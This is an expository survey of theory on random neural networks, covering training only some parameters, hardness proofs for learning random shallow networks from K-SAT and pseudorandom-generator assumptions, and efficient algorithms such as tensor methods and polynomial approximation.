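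In a 110-layer network, the scales and shifts made up 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. Training them alone gave 69.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, compared with 93.3 per cent for full training. An 866-layer network reached 82 per cent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in each channel gave at most 56 per cent, so both the position and the number of trainable parameters mattered.

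When only the scales and shifts of a 200-layer network were trained, its top five guesses included the right category for 32 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57 per cent, while training the output layer alone gave only 2.7 per cent.

Depth helps explain the difference. In a network with one hidden layer, multiplying a ReLU neuron's weighted sum by a positive γ has the same effect as multiplying its output weight by γ. In a deep network, changing the scales in one layer also changes the mixture of features that reaches the next, so the later features can adapt to the data. For about the same number of scales and shifts, adding layers improved accuracy more than widening them did. Training also worked partly by selection, since between a quarter and half of the scales ended up close to zero.

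### Training only the embeddings

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, first converts each input symbol and its position into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its intermediate layers process these lists, and an output layer turns the result into a prediction. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained the embeddings and the output layer but kept two intermediate layers random.

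They tested four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value attached to a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding two ten-digit numbers, and recognising whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table shows the median test accuracy over ten random starts. The width is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | Output only, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output trained, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 |
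|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

Trained embeddings make such a difference because they control the input to the random layers. Zhong and Andreas found that training confines the network's internal activity to a small subspace in which the random layers happen to perform the right computation. For modular addition, the learned embeddings place the numbers around circles, where addition corresponds to adding angles. Fully trained transformers often do the same. A wide random network has many subspaces to choose from, which is consistent with the failures at width 16.

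The method is much worse at memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas generated a random table of 262,144 entries, each assigning one of 512 values to a pair of numbers. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5 per cent of the entries, but one with random intermediate layers memorised only 4.5 per cent. The partly random network had fewer trainable parameters, but this explains only part of the gap. It stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained network. At 2.88 bits per parameter, it would have memorised about 32 per cent of the entries.

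### Training a fraction of the neurons

*Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* varies the proportion P of hidden neurons whose incoming weights can change. The other hidden neurons keep their random incoming weights, and the output layer is always trainable. The model is a random-features model at P = 0 and an ordinary network at P = 1.

The main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and targets of norm at most 1 in a given kernel's space. With probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of the trainable weights gives a mean squared error of at most a constant times

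[(P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) × m/log(m/δ)]^(−α).

The exponent α depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. The mismatch constants κ₀ and κ₁ bound how much each group's sampling distribution undersamples useful neurons, and they equal 1 when the match is perfect. The proof draws the "trainable" neurons from the best distribution for the whole class of targets instead of training them by gradient descent, so κ₁ = 1. A random neuron then counts as only 1/κ₀ of a trainable one.

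The paper works out these constants for ReLU neurons that have biases, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The random biases start τ times as large as the other weights, and each neuron's weights are then scaled to total length 1. This gives α = (d + 2)/(d − 1) and κ₀ = 4√2 τ(d + 1)/d. For d = 5 and τ = 10, κ₀ is about 68, and making about 4.1 per cent of the neurons trainable achieves 90 per cent of the possible reduction in the bound.

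This example starts from an unusually poor choice of random weights. With τ = 10, about 83 per cent of the random neurons have biases so large that they are either on or off over the whole sphere, so they add no nonlinearity. With τ = 1, only about 8 per cent have this problem, and by the formula about 38 per cent of the neurons must be trainable to get the same relative gain.

The 4.1 per cent figure also concerns an upper bound on the approximation error, not the result of training. It assumes a mismatch of 68, which is a generous estimate. The paper proves that for fine enough approximation, the actual mismatch is between about 17 and 34, and with those values the same formula gives a required proportion of between 8 and 16 per cent. Achieving 90 per cent of the reduction makes the bound ten times smaller, and making all the neurons trainable would reduce it by another factor of about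 160.

Separate experiments trained networks with up to 15 layers to fit three functions of one or two variables. In most cases, training error fell sharply when a small proportion of the neurons were made trainable, and more slowly as more were added. In five-layer networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer and smooth activations, training eight neurons per layer achieved more than 95 per cent of the error reduction from full training for all three functions. But a network can achieve nearly all of this reduction and still have a much larger error than a fully trained one. In one case, training two neurons per layer achieved 99 per cent of the reduction but left an error about 375 times that of the fully trained network.

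The random neurons also contributed to the fit. In six-layer networks with 32 trainable neurons per hidden layer, adding 224 random ones to each layer reduced the training error by 94 per cent. Part of this improvement may come from the extra trainable connections that came with the added neurons. These experiments did not measure the networks' accuracy on new inputs.

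## When are random networks of few layers provably hard to learn?

The target network can also have random weights, in which case the learner may be any efficient algorithm. Two kinds of theorem show that such networks can be hard to learn even with only two or three layers. In the first kind, all the weights are drawn at random, and an adversary then chooses the inputs. In the second, the inputs are Gaussian and an adversary chooses the weights, but a little random noise is then added to them.

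### Random weights and tailored inputs

In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi study targets with n inputs and m hidden ReLU neurons, which compute

h(x) = clip(max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, wₘ·x)).

The clip replaces any sum above 1 with 1. The hidden neurons have no biases, and the output weights are all 1. The number of hidden neurons, m, is about log²n for n inputs, so a network with 1,000 inputs has around 100 hidden neurons.

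The adversary may pick any input distribution after seeing the hidden weights. The learner must reach a mean squared error of at most 1/10 with probability at least 3/4. This is a modest demand, since always answering 1/2 already gives an error of at most 1/4.

Under an assumption about random logical formulas, no efficient learner can meet this requirement. The theorem covers independent weights that are Gaussian, uniform on an interval around zero, or fixed in size with random signs. It also covers neurons whose weight vectors are uniformly random points on a sphere, and convolutional networks that apply one random filter to non-overlapping patches of the input. The number of neurons can grow at any rate faster than log n, and the output weights can be random positive numbers.

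Therefore, no natural property of the weights makes learning easy for every input distribution. If 90 per cent of random networks had such a property, and an algorithm learned each of those networks 90 per cent of the time, it would succeed on a random network with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which the theorem rules out. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, for example, Gaussian weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so these properties are not enough.

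If the weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, the adversary needs inputs no longer than n^ε/σ, for any constant ε > 0. Under Xavier initialisation this length is n^(1/2+ε), only slightly more than √n, the length of a vector with n entries of ±1.

### The random K-SAT assumption

A K-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is an OR of K variables or their negations, such as "p or not q or r". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. In a random formula, the variables in each clause, and which of them are negated, are chosen at random.

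A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. With K = 3, any given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8. For 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.00002.

Recognising such a formula efficiently is much harder. An algorithm *refutes* random K-SAT formulas if it answers "satisfiable" on every satisfiable formula and "random" on a random one, with probability at least about 3/4 in each case. Refutation gets easier with more clauses, because contradictions between them are easier to find. For n variables, the best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n^(K/2) clauses.

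The random K-SAT assumption is that, for every power d, there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random formulas with n^d clauses. For d = 10, the algorithms just described fail when K = 21. Proofs that several restricted families of algorithms fail, including statistical ones, also support the assumption. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the assumption is much weaker than an earlier one in learning theory, which concerned formulas with less standard kinds of clause.

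This assumption can establish only limited hardness. *On Learning vs. Refutation* considers formulas that are an OR of ANDs, for which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz first used the assumption. Even the strongest plausible version of the assumption would prove only that learning these formulas takes quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n). An algorithm that Klivans and Servedio published in 2004 takes far longer, with a running time exponential in about n^(1/3).

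### From a formula to labelled examples

The proof reuses Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's test, which runs a learner on data made from a formula and checks its error. For a formula with N variables, the test makes labelled examples in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each example.
2. On heads, bundle together about log²N unused clauses from the formula and label the bundle 0.
3. On tails, make up the same number of new random clauses and label the bundle 1.

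If the formula is random, its clauses look just like the made-up ones, and the labels are coin flips that no learner can predict. If the formula has a satisfying assignment ψ, the labels follow a rule, because every clause in a bundle labelled 0 is true under ψ, while a bundle labelled 1 almost certainly contains a false clause. With K = 3 and 100 made-up clauses, the chance that ψ makes them all true is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000. The bundles have to grow faster than log N so that this chance shrinks faster than any polynomial.

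A small network can apply the rule. We represent true as +1 and false as −1, and encode each clause as N + 1 numbers in the input. The clause "p or not q or r" is false only if p, q and r are −1, +1 and −1, so its code has these values in the variables' positions. The last position contains −2, and all others contain 0. Each clause has its own hidden neuron, whose weights are the N values of ψ followed by a 1. If ψ makes the clause false, the neuron's weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1. Otherwise at least one variable does not match, so the sum is at most 1 − 2 = −1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

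The hidden neurons together count the false clauses, and the clip turns any positive count into a label of 1. For 1,000 variables and bundles of 100 clauses, this network has 100 neurons and 100,100 inputs.

The learner sees at most 1/9 of the examples, but the test measures its error on all of them. If ψ exists, the error should be at most 1/10. If the labels are coin flips, the learner's predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, will be wrong on about half of the examples it has not seen. Each of these mistakes adds at least 1/4 to the total squared error, so the average error is at least about 1/4 × 1/2 × 8/9 = 1/9, which is above 1/10.

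### Hiding the assignment in random weights

The network that takes the clauses as input has very unusual weights. Each neuron's weight vector is a copy of ψ on its own block of inputs and zero elsewhere. A learner for random networks need not succeed on this network, so the proof must first make it look like a random one.

Let W be the table of hidden weights, with one column per neuron. The output depends on the input x only through the weighted sums Wᵀx, and for any invertible matrix M,

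Wᵀx = (MW)ᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹x.

If we replace every input x by (Mᵀ)⁻¹x and keep the labels, the new examples fit a network with weights MW. It is difficult to make MW look like a fresh random draw because we don't know W, which contains the unknown assignment.

Daniely and Vardi build M as a grid of square blocks, with independent Gaussian numbers on the diagonal of each block and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of MW is then one Gaussian number multiplied by one entry of ψ (or by the 1 that follows it). Changing the sign of a Gaussian number doesn't change its distribution, so the entries of MW are independent Gaussians whatever ψ is. The same construction works for any other distribution symmetric around zero.

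The assignment is no longer visible in the weights alone, but the inputs have changed to match, so they depend on M and therefore on the random weights. The argument thus needs an adversary who chooses the inputs after seeing the weights.

The matrix M must not be too close to singular, or the new input vectors would be extremely long. Daniely and Vardi prove that the vectors' length is almost certainly at most about n log²n/σ. They then pad the vectors with zeros, which adds coordinates without adding length. For the length to be at most d^0.1/σ, where d is the number of coordinates, they pad from n coordinates to n²⁰. All but n of the coordinates are then always zero, quite unlike ordinary data.

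In 2018, Ohad Shamir proved a more limited result than Daniely and Vardi's. It uses the same K-SAT assumption and applies to similar networks whenever the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are. But it covers only learners, such as linear regression without a penalty, whose predictions stay the same when an invertible matrix transforms all the inputs. For such a learner, networks with weight matrices W and MW are equally hard to learn for any invertible matrix M, so if one network with linearly independent weight vectors is hard to learn, all of them are.

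Ordinary gradient descent lacks this invariance. For instance, stretching one input coordinate enlarges the gradient for its weights. A preprocessing step can make gradient descent invariant, but Shamir's theorem does not cover gradient descent without it. Daniely and Vardi apply a random transformation to the data instead of requiring the algorithm to be invariant, so their theorem holds for every efficient algorithm. They leave open whether the theorem holds without the clip.

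### Adding noise to an adversary's weights

When inputs are Gaussian, efficient algorithms can learn depth-2 networks without an output activation, provided the weight matrix is non-degenerate, meaning roughly that no neuron's weight vector is close to a combination of the others. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi ask in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* whether this also holds for deeper networks.

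The setting is smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses all the weights and biases, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ is then added to each of them. The learner sees examples labelled by the noisy network, and its running time may grow polynomially with 1/τ. The noise removes exact coincidences, such as two neurons with identical weights, so a problem that is hard only because of them becomes easy.

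Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved that depth-3 ReLU networks remain hard to learn in this setting if local pseudorandom generators exist. Small noise almost certainly makes every weight matrix non-degenerate, so their result implies that non-degenerate weights and Gaussian inputs are not enough to make depth-3 networks easy to learn.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random secret into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Oded Goldreich proposed a simple kind in 2000. The secret has n bits, and each output bit is the same function P applied to k secret bits, whose positions are chosen at random and made public. In one candidate, called XOR-MAJ, P is the exclusive-or of some of the k bits with the majority vote of the others. The generator is *local* if k stays constant as n grows.

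The assumption is that for every power s, some choice of k and P expands n secret bits into n^s output bits that are hard to tell from random ones. More precisely, no efficient algorithm's probability of answering "random" differs by more than 1/3 between the generator's output and truly random bits. With 1,000 secret bits and s = 2, the generator would produce a million output bits.

The proof turns each of the generator's output bits into a labelled example. The input describes the k positions, and the label depends on the bit. The secret is part of the target's weights, so a learner that predicted the labels of new examples would break the generator.

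A Gaussian input made of k blocks of n numbers can specify k positions. A number is marked if it is below a cutoff, chosen so that this happens with probability 1/n. If each block contains exactly one mark, and the marks are in different positions, they specify the k positions. This happens for a fraction of about e^(−k) of the inputs, or 1 in 150 when k is 5. The network outputs 0 on all other inputs, but the learner cannot ignore the rare inputs that specify positions because the proof requires an error of at most 1/n.

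When an input specifies k positions, the proof replaces them with the positions for the next output bit. Both sets of positions are uniformly random, so the inputs remain exactly Gaussian.

### Why small noise leaves the construction intact

In the depth-3 network, the first hidden layer computes the marks, and the second hidden layer contains neurons that can force the output to 0. Some do this when the input does not specify k positions, while others use the secret to do it when the positions' output bit is 1. A third group does it when the input contains a number too close to the cutoff for the first layer to mark clearly. The output neuron computes max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of these neurons' outputs.

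The network leaves a wide margin between two cases. Except on inputs very close to the cutoff, which need separate treatment, either all the veto neurons' weighted sums are at most −1, or at least one is 2 or more. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi choose τ so small that the noise almost certainly shifts each of these sums by at most 1/2, and each weight or bias by at most 1/10.

A neuron whose sum was −1 before the noise now has a sum of at most −1/2, so its ReLU still outputs exactly 0. If all the veto neurons are off, the noise affects the network's output only through the output bias, which is now between 0.9 and 1.1. A neuron whose sum was 2 still outputs at least 1.5. Its outgoing weight is at least 0.9 in size, so it subtracts at least 1.35 from a bias of at most 1.1, and the network still outputs exactly 0.

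These margins also let whoever runs the proof's test supply the noisy network's labels without knowing the secret. They can draw the noise themselves, but they do not know the exact weights of the veto neurons that use the secret. Those exact weights don't affect the labels, because the neurons are either completely off or strong enough to force the output to 0.

The noise must be very small, though. The first hidden layer must switch a mark on or off within an interval of width 1/n², so the network magnifies any error in that layer's biases by a factor of about n². With n = 1,000, the noise must be well below one millionth. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* points out that very large noise would amount to drawing all the weights at random, and leaves open whether random ReLU networks can be learned efficiently from Gaussian inputs.

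If local pseudorandom generators exist, a similar construction gives depth-2 networks that are also hard to learn, provided the inputs are already close to bits. Each of the d inputs is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, and small random noise is added to both the inputs and the weights.

Both theorems require a ReLU on the output neuron, which the efficient algorithms for depth-2 networks do not allow. For Gaussian inputs and non-degenerate weights, the paper does not settle two cases that fall between the positive and negative results: depth 2 with an output ReLU, and depth 3 without one.

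### Do the assumptions still stand?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known assumption about the hardest 3-SAT formulas. It held that solving them takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain that for every fixed K, the new algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments in time 2 to the power of a constant times

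n log log n/√(log n).

The algorithms work on every K-SAT formula, so they can also refute random ones, but not in polynomial time. For a million variables, with the constant set to 1, the running time is 2 raised to a power of about 700,000, compared with about 199 for n¹⁰. The random K-SAT assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, so these algorithms don't contradict it.

The new algorithms are also far from practical. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, studied random 3-SAT formulas with close to the number of clauses at which they typically become unsatisfiable. They found that OpenAI's proof guarantees no improvement over trying every assignment unless there are more than 2 to the power of 500 billion variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the bounds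 for Anthropic's algorithm. Its proven running time is still estimated to beat the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only above about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables.

One argument for the random K-SAT assumption is that decades of research have not produced an algorithm that breaks it. The refutations do weaken this argument, because the exponential time hypothesis had similar support. A month before that hypothesis was refuted, *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) adopted a stronger version of the K-SAT assumption and stated that refuting it would be a breakthrough in SAT algorithms.

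*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) describes subexponential-time algorithms that can distinguish the output of local pseudorandom generators from random bits. These attacks do not contradict the assumption, which again rules out only polynomial-time attacks.

*Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) comes closer, with a polynomial-time attack on XOR-MAJ for specially constructed positions. These positions have expansion, meaning that any small group of output bits depends on many different secret bits. Cryptographers had conjectured that expansion was enough to make a version of XOR-MAJ secure. But Daniely, Srebro and Vardi assume uniformly random positions and do not rely on XOR-MAJ in particular, so their assumption also appears to stand. In November 2026, Vardi still listed results based on both assumptions among the known lower bounds for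 learning.

If the random K-SAT assumption failed, the lattice-based proofs of hardness for networks with adversarial weights would still hold. But the theorem about random weights would need a new proof, because its disguise works only when the unknown weights are all +1 or −1 and in known places. The networks might still be hard to learn, since a fast test for random formulas would not by itself provide a way to learn the networks.

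## When are random networks of few layers provably easy to learn?

In this section the random weights again belong to the target network, and the learner may be any efficient algorithm. But the input distribution is now chosen before the weights are drawn, so it can't be tailored to them. Efficient algorithms can then recover the weights of random depth-2 networks from Gaussian inputs. They can also approximate random networks of any constant depth for a much wider range of input distributions.

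### Recovering the weights of a depth-2 network

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) studies ReLU targets with d standard Gaussian inputs, m hidden neurons and no activation on the output neuron. As before, hidden neuron i has weight vector wᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ. We can assume every wᵢ has length 1, since rescaling aᵢ and bᵢ compensates for any other length. Its algorithm finds the weights from averages over labelled examples.

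For a Gaussian input, the average of a function times the coordinate xⱼ equals the average of the function's derivative with respect to xⱼ. A neuron depends on xⱼ only through w·x, so its derivative has a factor of wⱼ, the jth entry of w. Multiplying by three different coordinates gives three such factors. The average of y·xⱼxₖxₗ is therefore a sum to which each neuron contributes the product of its jth, kth and lth weights, times a coefficient that depends only on aᵢ and bᵢ. (If a coordinate appears more than once, a Hermite polynomial replaces the plain product.) These averages form a third-order tensor, a table with three indices, which has a million entries when there are 100 inputs.

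A table of averages over pairs of coordinates would not be enough. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have equal coefficients, for example, rotating them all within the space they span leaves the table of pairs unchanged. With three or more indices, there is only one way to split the table into such terms, provided the weight vectors are linearly independent. The algorithm finds this split in five steps:

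1. Estimate the tables with one, two, three and four indices from the examples.
2. Choose two random vectors g and h. Use each to collapse the three-index table into a matrix, A for g and B for h, by taking a weighted sum over the last index. Neuron i then contributes wᵢwᵢᵀ to A with an extra factor of wᵢ·g, and to B with an extra factor of wᵢ·h.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of AB⁻¹, using a pseudoinverse if there are fewer neurons than inputs. These eigenvectors are the weight vectors, up to sign, and their eigenvalues are the ratios (wᵢ·g)/(wᵢ·h).
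4. Do the same with the four-index table to find any neurons that are missing from the three-index one.
5. Solve linear equations for the biases and output weights using the tables with two and three indices, and for the signs using the table with one.

Step 4 is needed because a neuron's coefficient in the three-index table is proportional to aᵢbᵢ, which is zero if the neuron has no bias. Its coefficient in the four-index table is proportional to aᵢ(bᵢ² − 1), which is zero if the bias is 1 or −1. No value of the bias makes both coefficients zero. For a random network without biases, the three-index table is entirely zero, so the algorithm relies entirely on step 4.

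The number of examples needed grows polynomially with 1/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. s is zero if the weight vectors are linearly dependent and small if they nearly are. For a Xavier network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, s is typically about 1 − √(50/100), or 0.29. With 100 hidden neurons, it is still on the order of 1/100. The output weights must also not be too close to zero, and the smallest of 50 Gaussian weights in absolute value is typically about a fortieth of their standard deviation. A random network therefore meets the conditions with high probability.

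Awasthi and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers every weight to within ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the biases are not too large. A neuron with a large positive bias is almost always on, so it behaves like a linear function. No algorithm can tell several such neurons apart with a reasonable amount of data, so this one fits a single linear function to their combined output, using at most two extra ReLU neurons.

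A network with more hidden neurons than inputs cannot have linearly independent weight vectors, but using larger tables avoids this problem. With 100 inputs, each neuron has 5,050 different products of two weights, and the lists of these products can be linearly independent for up to 5,050 neurons. The algorithm can then learn nearly 5,000 neurons from tables with up to six indices, provided the weights contain some random noise, as random weights do. It may no longer distinguish wᵢ from −wᵢ, but it can still predict well by including both versions of each neuron in a final regression.

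The running time and the number of examples are polynomial but may be large. To estimate a table with k indices to a total error of η, the proof uses about dᵏm²/η² examples, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. For d = 100 inputs, m = 50 neurons, k = 4 indices and η = 0.1, this is 2.5 × 10¹³ examples. The method also depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Extending it to other distributions requires their "score functions", which are built from derivatives of the input density and, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, are usually hard to compute.

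### Random networks of constant depth

*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* covers deeper targets and many more input distributions. The target has Xavier weights, no biases and a fixed number of layers, and each hidden layer must be wider than some constant. The activation has slope at most a constant L and is scaled so that its mean square is 1 for a standard Gaussian input, which turns ReLU into √2 max(0, z).

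The inputs may follow any distribution on the sphere of radius √d, where d is the input dimension. They could be uniformly random ±1 bits, for example, or photographs rescaled to length √d. For every constant ε > 0, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose predictions differ from the target's output by at most ε, on average over the inputs, the training examples and the draw of the target. The outputs are typically about 1 in size, so ε = 0.1 means an error of around 10 per cent.

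Because the error is averaged over targets, the algorithm can fail on a few of them, hence the "most" in the title. For instance, if the average error is 0.01, at most one network in ten can have an error above 0.1. The "almost" refers to the accuracy. The algorithm is a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), so its running time is polynomial for each fixed ε, but the exponent may grow quickly as ε shrinks.

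### Replacing activations with polynomials

The proof shows that a random network is close to a low-degree polynomial. For any fixed input x on the sphere, each weighted sum in the first hidden layer is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 over the random draw of the weights. The activation can therefore be expanded in Hermite polynomials even if the inputs are far from Gaussian.

Suppose we keep only the Hermite components of the activation up to degree n. For one neuron, the mean squared error is the share of the activation above degree n. In a depth-2 network, the output neuron sums these errors with random weights of either sign, so they largely cancel, and the output has the same mean squared error as a single neuron. For ReLU, the share above degree 2 is 2.3 per cent, so a quadratic polynomial has a typical error of √0.023, or 0.15. A degree-4 polynomial has a typical error just below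 0.1.

For deeper targets, the proof constructs a "shadow network" with the same weights as the target but polynomial activations of degree n. Each hidden layer multiplies the degree by n, so a shadow network of depth i computes a polynomial of degree n^(i−1).

The second hidden layer of the shadow network receives slightly inaccurate inputs, and a polynomial can magnify small errors greatly if its input is large. Wide layers prevent this because the mean square of their outputs is almost always close to 1, which keeps the next layer's weighted sums close to standard Gaussian. The proof bounds the error after each layer by a constant times the square root of the error before it, plus the error from replacing the activation. If we ignore the constants, an error bound of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 after one more layer and 0.1 after two.

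The square root comes from an unnecessarily loose step in the proof. Two unit vectors at distance e have an inner product of exactly 1 − e²/2, but the proof uses only that it is at least 1 − e. With the exact value, each layer multiplies the error by a constant instead of taking its square root. The degree needed at depth 3 then grows like 1/ε⁴ rather than 1/ε⁸.

A target that is close to a polynomial is straightforward to learn. The learner can compute every product of inputs up to the required degree and fit their coefficients by linear regression. It can also train a ReLU network from Xavier weights by stochastic gradient descent. Daniely proved in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (2017) that this learns polynomials of constant degree whose coefficients are at most polynomially large. Yehudai and Shamir give a short proof for learners with one hidden layer. They show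 that the trained network's average loss is not much worse than that of the best such polynomial, so the target only needs to be approximately polynomial.

The target network and the learner's initial network both have random weights here, but the weights are drawn separately and the architectures can differ. The learner does not have to find the target's hidden neurons or improve its own features during training, because fixed random features can already fit low-degree polynomials.

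### Running time and accuracy

Let N be the total number of inputs and neurons in the target. The running time and the number of examples are N raised to a constant times

(14(L + 1)³/ε)^((i−1)2^(i−1)).

For L = 1, ε = 0.1 and depth 2, the expression in brackets is 1,120 and is squared, so the exponent is 1,254,400 before the constant. With 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output, N is 151, and the bound has about 2.7 million digits. At depth 3, the exponent is 1,120⁸, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

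Most of this comes from using one formula for every depth and activation. For depth 2, two of the paper's lemmas give a degree of about 2L²/ε², which is 200 in this example. For ReLU, the direct calculation above shows that degree 4 is enough. A polynomial of degree 4 in 100 inputs has about 4.6 million coefficients, so a computer could fit it.

High accuracy requires polynomials of much higher degree. The share of a ReLU above degree k shrinks only as k^(−3/2), so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the required degree from 4 to about 90. A polynomial of degree 90 in 100 inputs has around 7 × 10⁵⁵ coefficients.

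Smooth activations need much lower degrees. For a sigmoid built from the Gaussian integral, the part above degree n shrinks like 2^(−n). At depth 2, degree 9 is then enough for an error of 0.1 and degree 16 for 0.01. In general, the exponent in the running time becomes a constant times

(log(14(L + 1)³/ε))^(i−1).

The same bound holds for a smooth version of ReLU. Even if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the running time is only quasipolynomial.

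It is an open question whether any algorithm can learn random networks in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε under every input distribution on the sphere. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* notes that this is open even for depth-2 targets with two hidden ReLU neurons. Yehudai and Shamir showed that polynomials and kernels cannot efficiently fit even a single ReLU neuron precisely, so these methods cannot provide such an algorithm. Other methods can learn a single neuron in polynomial time under any input distribution, according to the survey of earlier work in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*. For Gaussian inputs, the tensor method reaches high accuracy by finding the network's weights.

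### Why the hardness theorems still hold

These results are compatible with the theorems that random depth-2 networks and noisy depth-3 networks are hard to learn, because the settings differ. The table compares the settings for targets with d inputs. The lengths in the first column assume Xavier weights, and c can be any positive constant.

| | Depth 2, tailored inputs | Depth 3, noisy weights | Constant depth, PTAS | Depth 2, tensor method |
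|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning is | Hard | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| What happens last | An adversary picks the inputs | Noise changes the adversary's weights | The weights are drawn | The weights are drawn |
| Inputs | Any, up to length d^(1/2+c) | Gaussian | Any of length √d | Gaussian |
| Random part of the weights | All hidden weights | Noise well below 1/d | All weights | All weights |
| Output neuron | Clip | ReLU | No activation | No activation |
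| Accuracy required | Squared error of 1/10 | Squared error of 1/√d | Any constant ε | Any ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε |

The approximation scheme can reach an error as small as the one in the first column, so the accuracy required does not explain why those targets are hard. The order in which the weights and inputs are chosen matters most. For example, consider a clipped target from *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* with 100 hidden neurons and Xavier weights. If an input of length √d is chosen before the weights are drawn, each neuron outputs 0.4 on average. The sum is then about 40, give or take 6, and the clipped output is almost certainly 1, so a learner that always answers 1 would do very well.

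In the hardness proof, by contrast, about half of the examples have the label 0, which requires all 100 neurons to be off. For an input chosen before the weights are drawn, this happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An adversary who has seen the weights can find such inputs and use them for half of the data.

The polynomial approximation does not help against tailored inputs for the same reason. For each input on the sphere, the polynomial is accurate for most draws of the weights, so it is accurate on average under any input distribution chosen before the weights are drawn. But for any particular draw, there may be some inputs on which it is far off, and an adversary who chooses inputs after the draw can use only those.

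For noisy depth-3 networks, the noise is added last but is too small to disturb the adversary's construction. The required accuracy also matters, because at a squared error of 1/√d the degree of the approximating polynomial has to grow with d, and the running time is then no longer polynomial even if all the weights are random. The approximation scheme answers the earlier open question about random ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs only for constant accuracy, since an efficient learner in that setting must run in time polynomial in 1/ε.

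### Are these networks easy because they are uninteresting?

*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* suggests random networks as candidates for a rich family of deep models that can be learned efficiently. Researchers know of very few such families. One can object that if a network is close to a low-degree polynomial, its depth contributes little. A kernel method can learn the polynomial without training any hidden layers, so the theorem cannot explain why trained deep networks do better than kernels.

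The objection is right about coarse accuracy, but networks whose weights aren't random can also be close to polynomials of fairly low degree. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, consider constant-depth networks whose inputs are uniformly random bits. If the activation is smooth, like tanh or GELU, and no weight matrix can stretch a vector too much, then the network is close to a polynomial whose degree is at most a power of log d. Xavier matrices meet the condition on stretching with high probability when neighbouring layers have similar widths, but the result also covers trained or adversarially chosen weights that meet it.

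Their proof also replaces activations with polynomials, but it cannot rely on averages over random weights. The polynomial must therefore be accurate throughout an interval, which requires a higher degree. The theorem is informative only for very large networks. For one hidden layer, with all constants set to 1, the bound on the degree is (log d)¹², which falls below √d only when d exceeds about 10⁴⁹.

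Ren and colleagues use this theorem to identify functions that constant-depth networks of this kind cannot approximate. With eight inputs, their example combines three sums, scaled to have equal mean squares:

- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

With 1,024 inputs there are ten such sums, and 60 per cent of the function's mean square is at degree 32 or higher. A network whose depth grows like log d can learn these functions in polynomial time when trained one layer at a time. The first layer finds which products of two inputs occur in the target. Each later layer multiplies products that earlier layers found, so the learner doesn't have to search through all the high-degree products. Random networks of constant depth with smooth activations practically never compute such functions, which supports the objection that these networks leave out much of what makes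 depth useful.

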